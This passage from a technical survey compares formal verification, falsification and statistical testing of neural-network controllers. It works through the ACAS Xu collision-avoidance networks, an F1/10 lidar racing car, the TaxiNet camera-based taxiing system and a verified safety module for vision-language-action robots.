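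The method saves more runs when the event is rarer. Nine stages, each with a probability of one tenth, give an overall probability of one in a billion. With 1,000 runs per stage, 9,000 in all, the standard error would be about 30% of the estimate if the copied runs were independent. In practice it is larger, because copied runs share part of their history.

The stages must also lead towards failure. If a tester ranked the noise-free carts by how close they stop to the wall, the slowest would rank near the top, with a margin of 0.095 metres, but copying them would never produce a crash.

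### Sequential tests of temporal formulas

When a formula only has to hold often enough, statistical model checking can test it by simulating runs, checking the formula on each, and applying a statistical test to the results. *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2020) credits Younes and Simmons with pioneering the approach. *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015) notes that the formula needs time bounds. The cart's requirement therefore becomes G_[0,50] (d > 0), where the interval is long enough for even the slowest cart.

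Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe a test between two hypotheses: the formula holds with probability at least p₀, or with probability at most p₁. Between p₁ and p₀ either answer is acceptable. Without this gap, no test could keep both kinds of error rare. After s passes and f failures, the sequential probability ratio test computes

L = (p₁/p₀)ˢ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ᶠ.

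The test accepts the lower probability once L reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts the higher one once L falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise simulates another run. (Legay and Delahaye's text swaps the two verdicts.) The intended risk of rejecting a good system is α, and that of accepting a bad one is β. The thresholds are approximate, but they guarantee that the two actual risks add up to at most α + β.

With p₀ = 0.999, p₁ = 0.995 and both risks set to 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Each pass multiplies L by 0.996 and each failure multiplies it by 5. The test accepts the system after 734 passes without a failure, and one failure raises the number of passes required by about 400. The test rejects the system if two of the first 70 runs fail. The cart satisfies the formula with probability 0.9948, so rejection is correct, and the test takes about 740 runs on average to reach a decision. A fixed-size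 test with the same risks needs about 1,830 runs and accepts the system if no more than four fail.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many states the system has, which makes the method attractive for large networks. But every choice in the model must have a probability. The thermostat in the first section may switch on at any temperature between 18 and 19 degrees, and the model gives no probabilities for these temperatures. A simulator has to pick one by some rule, so the result depends on both that rule and the thermostat.

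### Part-X

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, try to draw a conclusion from adaptive tests by modelling what lies between them. Part-X divides the space of inputs into boxes and fits a Gaussian process in each one. This is a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested inputs and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The method then repeats the following cycle:

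1. In each undecided box, run some tests spread over the box and some where the model expects low robustness.
2. Mark the box as satisfying if even the pessimistic predictions are positive, and as violating if even the optimistic ones are negative.
3. Split the boxes that remain undecided. Keep testing the marked ones, and reopen any whose mark no longer fits.

When the budget runs out, the models give an estimate of the falsifying volume, the fraction of the input space that violates the requirement.

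The error bounds assume that the input space is closed and bounded, and that robustness is bounded and smooth within pieces of that space. They also assume that the initial samples give a model that passes cross-validation, and that the model's variance and smoothness parameters are known. In practice, Part-X estimates the variance from the same tests.

Even under these assumptions, the guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. For one box with n samples, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at least (ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n. With n = 40 and α = 0.05, δ is 0.28. The overall bound is the product of the bounds for each box, which is below 4% for ten such boxes.

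The experiments are more encouraging. Pedrielli and colleagues tested a system that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive, with the initial roll, pitch and yaw as inputs. They ran Part-X 50 times with 5,000 simulations each and compared the results with those from 250,000 uniform random simulations.

| Initial altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Falsifying volume, Part-X (95% interval) | Falsifying volume, random |
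|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 0.0687% (0.0671 to 0.0702) | 0.0679% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0.00033% (0 to 0.00093) | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0.0000004% (0 to 0.0000048) | 0 |

At 2,300 feet the two estimates agree, and Part-X's interval is about eight times as narrow. At 2,338.4 feet Part-X found crashes that random testing missed. At 2,350 feet neither method found a crash. The zero-failure bound for 250,000 random passes is 0.0012%, about 250 times Part-X's upper limit, and the whole difference comes from relying on the Gaussian processes. Part-X's interval measures only how much the 50 repetitions vary, so an error common to all of them would not widen it. In the 2026 competition, requirements with known violations were given upper bounds of zero, which shows that relying on the Gaussian processes can be a mistake.

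### Distribution, simulator and controller

Every failure rate depends on the distribution of runs. Corso and colleagues note that this distribution comes from expert knowledge or from data, and either can be wrong. The cart fails in 0.52% of runs if all speeds from 0.1 to 2.01 are equally likely, but in 9.1% if a depot releases carts only at speeds above 1.9. Tests drawn from the first distribution would not reveal the second rate, however many were run.

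The simulator's accuracy matters as much. If the real brakes deliver 0.9 where the simulator assumes 1, every cart travelling at 1.8 metres per second or faster crashes, and those speeds make up 11% of the range. Dietrich and colleagues deliberately created a similar mismatch. They computed a set of safe starting states for a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated one that brakes at 3. About 0.85% of the supposedly safe states led to a collision.

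Finally, passed tests apply only to the controller that was tested. When He and colleagues compared the Go2's original and improved controllers on runs matched by random seed, the improved controller succeeded in 681 runs where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. A robot that keeps learning after its tests, or receives an update, therefore needs to be tested again.

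Choosing among versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains ten controllers that each fail in 1% of runs, gives each one 300 tests and releases one that passes them all. Each controller has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300, so if their tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The developer has to test the chosen controller again on fresh runs before the 95% applies to it.

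## Proof and testing on the same controllers

Proof and testing are easiest to compare on systems that researchers have studied with both. Three examples are collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, a small racing car that steers by laser scanner, and an aircraft that taxis by camera. In each case, one method gave reassuring results, but another method or the physical machine exposed failures.

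### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first stored the best advisory for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks that together approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 rectified linear neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs.

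*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that can prove properties of each network in isolation. It extends the simplex method, which solves linear constraints by repeatedly adjusting variables that are out of bounds. Reluplex treats each neuron's input z and output r as separate variables that may temporarily break the rule r = max(0, z), then adjusts them until the rule holds. It splits a neuron into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 only after five such repairs. Often, only about 10% of the neurons needed splitting.

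The paper reports results for ten properties. Two require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. It took four and a half days to prove another property for 41 networks and timed out on four others. Reluplex also found violations of two properties, though the researchers later judged one of these acceptable. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic and monitors the accumulated error, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

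A proof that the aircraft will turn does not show that it will miss the intruder. Developers had tested this in 1.5 million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 10,000. The usual risk measure compares the number of collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that a system can reduce the total and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

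Closed-loop proofs existed too, but for easier cases. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. According to Bak and Tran, the HorizontalCAS proof used smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. It still took 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. Other researchers had verified ACAS Xu itself, but only from small sets of starting states.

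#### Working backward from a collision

Bak and Tran analyzed the full range of speeds by starting from the collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the collision states into small pieces by position, heading, speed and last advisory.
2. For each piece, compute exactly which states lead into it one second later under that advisory.
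3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the rounded values, and keep only the states for which a network issues the advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive.

Rounding leaves only finitely many inputs to run the networks on, so the method needs no bounds on neurons and works for networks of any size. Its answer is exact for a controller that rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran replay a collision without rounding to check whether the original controller also collides. If it doesn't, they refine the grid.

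The first attempt had 1,267,200 pieces and usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. The collisions occurred under favourable assumptions, with exact sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider that jump a likely cause.

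Bak and Tran also obtained a proof for aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million pieces. They found another collision at 964 feet per second. The proof applies only to the controller with rounded inputs, so engineers would have to build the rounding into the aircraft for the proof to hold. It also rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets would extend the analysis to continuous time. This gap does not affect the collisions they found.

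They also ran 150 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter, under the same assumptions. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, an average of 17 runs in 1.5 million ended in a collision. In all of these collisions, the system's own aircraft flew slower than 453 feet per second, whereas the backward analysis found a case at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 collisions in 1.5 million runs, so a test of that size would find none about 93% of the time.

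Backward analysis is also possible without rounding. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) bounds the network between linear functions over all states that could precede a collision. The resulting set over-approximates the states that lead to a collision within the time horizon, so any state outside it is safe under the unmodified network for that time. The method requires linear plant equations.

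### A racing car with a laser scanner

The F1/10 is a small autonomous racing car that measures distances with a laser scanner (lidar). In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer it around a right-angled turn in a hallway. They used Verisig to try to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting position in a range 20 centimetres wide.

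The proof needs equations for the scanner as well as the car. In the model, each reading is the distance along a ray to the first wall. If the car's heading is uncertain, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the proof has to cover both cases. The network took only about 10% of the computing time. Verisig verified seven of 12 controllers that use 21 of the 1,081 rays in a complete scan. For one controller with 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 pieces of the starting range, and with 61 rays it verified nothing.

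Ivanov and colleagues then ran each of the 12 controllers on the physical car ten times in a hallway with its reflective surfaces mostly covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The table groups the results by how finely they had to divide the starting range for the proof.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
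|---|---|---|
| Verified in pieces 0.5 cm wide (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified only in pieces 0.2 cm wide (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not verified (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, 91% of runs were safe with verified controllers and 90% with unverified ones. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe performance in this setting. But the unverified controllers did about as well, so the data support only the weaker claim that the model was roughly accurate there.

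In the unmodified hallway, the difficulty of the proof was more informative than whether it succeeded. Controllers that needed smaller pieces react more strongly to small changes in their inputs, which plausibly also makes them vulnerable to bad readings. However, the first and second groups in the table were trained with different algorithms, which may explain the difference.

Most of the additional crashes came from faulty lidar readings. When a ray reflects off a shiny surface, the scanner reports open space in that direction, and the model does not account for this error. One verified controller was safe in nine of ten runs when the surfaces were covered, but in none when they were uncovered. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the same controller was safe in only 24% of runs. They could not train a controller that tolerated such faults.

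*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats these readings as adversarial noise. A simple bound on sensor error, like the one in the level-set analysis of uncertain states, would not help much here. A wall 1 metre away can appear 5 metres away, and allowing a 4-metre error on every ray would permit almost any scan. A useful model would also have to limit how many rays can fail at once.

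### An aircraft that taxis by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering command. Three groups have analyzed TaxiNet, but they used different image formats and versions of the network, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

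#### Testing in changing light

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the taxiing system with VerifAI, a falsification toolkit, and the flight simulator X-Plane. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. Of about 4,000 random runs, only 55.2% met this requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

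Plotting robustness against each condition showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, at an intersection with another runway, and on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon failures, because shadows are sharpest without clouds. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, every failing run met the requirement, so the fault was in the network and not in the steering formula.

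Retraining on images from all these conditions raised the success rate to 82% and reduced runway departures to 3.9%. A training set that covered the conditions more evenly reduced departures to 0.6%. The intersection remained a problem, probably because few training images showed it.

#### A generator in place of the camera

A proof for TaxiNet has to specify which images the camera can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network, a generator, to produce runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that account for variation between images taken from the same state. They connected the generator to the controller and treated the pair as one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They then divided the states into cells, bounded the steering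 command in each, and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of runway, and the extra inputs were meant to capture differences along it, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. The proof doesn't cover shadows or intersections that are missing from these images. Katz and colleagues measure the generator's quality by the distance from each training image to the closest image it can produce. This measure can detect a generator that reproduces its training data badly, but not conditions that the data leave out. One of their generators showed signs of mode collapse, meaning that it produced too little variety, which can make a proof easier but less valuable.

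*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method yet exists for modelling the range of images a camera might encounter. Recent work has mainly tightened the calculation. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyzes two control steps together. With coarse cells, this proved safety at three seconds, where analyzing one step at a time failed. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the extra inputs, so each state has exactly one image. This avoids variation that no camera would produce, but it also excludes real variation between images from the same state.

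#### A level set from simulator images

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) used a level-set solver to compute every state from which the aircraft leaves the runway. The solver needs the controller's output only at grid points, so they did not need a generator. They rendered an image in X-Plane at each of about a million points and ran the network on it.

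Repeating the computation with perfect position estimates isolated the effect of the network. The unsafe set was larger with the real network, especially near the edges of the runway. An aircraft that is close to an edge and points away from the centreline sees only a small part of the runway, and the network then misjudges the aircraft's position.

The method systematically finds such failures, which random tests might miss, but it doesn't prove that the remaining states are safe. The grid points are 0.22 metres, 1.5 metres and 0.56 degrees apart, and the method doesn't bound the network's output between them. Each result also applies to only one set of conditions, so finding the shadow problem would require new images and a new computation for different times of day.

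### The methods side by side

Corso and colleagues distinguish white-box methods, which use knowledge of a system's internals, from black-box methods, which only run the system and observe the result. Networks with millions or billions of parameters generally require black-box methods. In the table below, a favourable answer means the method reports safety, finds a plan or finds no failure. The last column gives the largest example discussed so far.

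| Method | Access needed | Meaning of a favourable answer | Meaning of an unfavourable answer | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite abstraction | plant equations, bounds on the network | every run of the model satisfies the formula | the violation may be spurious | HorizontalCAS, 74 million cells |
| Backward analysis with rounding | linear plant equations, running the network | the controller with rounded inputs is safe at every check | a real failure of the model, if it recurs without rounding | ACAS Xu, 45 networks of 300 neurons |
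| Level sets on a grid | plant equations, controller output at grid points | safe, apart from numerical error | unsafe, apart from numerical error | 5 variables, with a camera |
| Learned value function with sampling | plant equations, simulator | few of the states marked safe fail, at a stated confidence | other states may still be safe | 40 variables, no disturbances |
| Set propagation | plant equations, network weights | no run of the model fails within the horizon | inconclusive until a single run confirms it | 12 variables, under 1,000 neurons |
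| Barrier certificate | plant equations, network weights | no run of the model ever fails | inconclusive | 9 variables, no learned controller |
| Planning with temporal goals | plant simulator | one simulated motion completes the task | inconclusive | 20 dimensions, free movement |
| Falsification | simulator | inconclusive | a real failure of the simulated system | 60 variables, 20 aircraft |
| Statistical testing | simulator or physical system, distribution of runs | the failure rate is below a bound, at a stated confidence | the failure rate may exceed the bound | four-legged robot with 12 controlled joints |

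### Models, simulators and physical systems

A common objection to formal verification is that it proves something about a model, and the physical system may behave differently. This happened with the F1/10 car, where a verified controller crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. Simulated tests with the same model would not have revealed the problem, because the proof covers every run of the model and the controller would have passed them all.

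The objection is stronger when a simulator is more realistic than any model a verifier can handle. X-Plane draws shadows, so Fremont and colleagues could find the shadow problem. Ivanov and colleagues, by contrast, removed the car's sideways slip from their equations because most verification tools don't support the arctangent, though they saw no significant loss of accuracy. Engineers can also test the physical system, which includes effects that nobody thought to model.

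A proof can cover a whole range of models at once, while a simulated test covers only the ones the tester tried. Suppose the braking cart starts at up to 1.9 metres per second, and its brakes may slow it at anything from 0.96 to 1 metre per second squared instead of exactly 1. In the worst case the cart stops after 1.9²/(2 × 0.96) = 1.88 metres, within the 1.9 metres available when braking begins. The proof therefore applies to every physical cart whose brakes are in this range, if the other assumptions hold.

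#### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks how closely a physical system follows its model. Engineers run both from the same starting state with the same inputs and record the largest difference. If the real cart's distance to the wall is always within 0.2 metres of the model's, the real cart is safe whenever the model's margin is above 0.2 metres. The margin is that large for starting speeds between about 0.23 and 1.77 metres per second. At 1.9 metres per second it is only 0.095 metres, so the proof for the model would not guarantee that the real cart is safe.

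The 0.2-metre difference comes from a finite number of tests, so the combined argument is no stronger than those tests. The tests also have to include the conditions in which the system will operate. An engineer who tested the F1/10 car only with the reflective surfaces covered would have concluded that the lidar model was accurate.

#### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. On the F1/10 car, it could compare each lidar ray with the known shape of the hallway and raise an alarm when a ray appears to pass through a wall. Monitoring the safety requirement itself would be less useful, because the alarm would come only when the car was already too close to the wall.

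An alarm also has to come while a safe action is still available. Suppose the cart approaches at 1.9 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by only 0.9 metres per second squared. It needs 2.01 metres to stop, but the neuron starts braking at 1.9 metres. A monitor that measures the brakes only at that point will detect the problem but can't prevent the crash. If the cart tests its brakes briefly at 5 metres, it can start braking earlier.

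### Controllers too large to verify

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), RT-2, which generates robot actions in the same way as words, was a turning point. Such models are far larger than the networks that set propagation can handle, which had at most a thousand neurons in the 2026 ARCH benchmarks.

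Most safety methods for vision-language-action models therefore don't attempt a proof. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes SafeVLA, which assigns a cost to dangerous behaviour and trains the model to keep the total cost below a limit. This can make the model safer, but it guarantees nothing about an individual run. *Pre-VLA* (2026) proposes runtime verification, which checks the model during operation.

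Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, verify a small part of the controller instead. In their design, FEARL, the large model interprets the images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a safety module. This module, which has only two layers of 32 neurons, also receives simple sensor readings such as lidar distances and makes the final choice of the robot's action.

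The module might be required never to choose "forward" when the lidar shows an obstacle just ahead, whatever list of numbers it receives from the large model. The proof can therefore ignore how the large model works, and the requirement holds even if that model misreads the scene.

Corsi and colleagues verified the module with ε-ProVe, which searches for boxes of inputs in which the module is safe. With an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model as the large part, ε-ProVe certified 91.2% of the module's input space in 45 minutes. Outside this region, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The shield reduced the share of simulated runs that violated a requirement from 2.7% to zero. It replaced only 1.13% of actions, but the success rate still fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

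FEARL gives up several guarantees that smaller controllers can have:

- **Every state.** ε-ProVe relies on random samples. In the simulated tests, its target was that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. As with learned value functions, this does not limit how often the robot fails in operation.
- **The closed loop.** Like Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the method checks single decisions and uses no plant equations. Someone still has to show that a robot that obeys the requirements will avoid collisions.
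- **The meaning of the scene.** The requirements can refer only to simple sensor readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass that a robot should not put down near the edge of a table, which lidar distances and robot position cannot express.

Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of FEARL on a physical robot that navigates indoors. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and a collision rate of 27.8% without it. By the zero-failure formula, 18 passes are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%. The researchers state that the guarantee depends on properly calibrated sensors. Calibration would not prevent the fault that caused most of the F1/10 car's additional crashes, in which the lidar registers a reflective wall as open space. A verified module could drive into such a wall.
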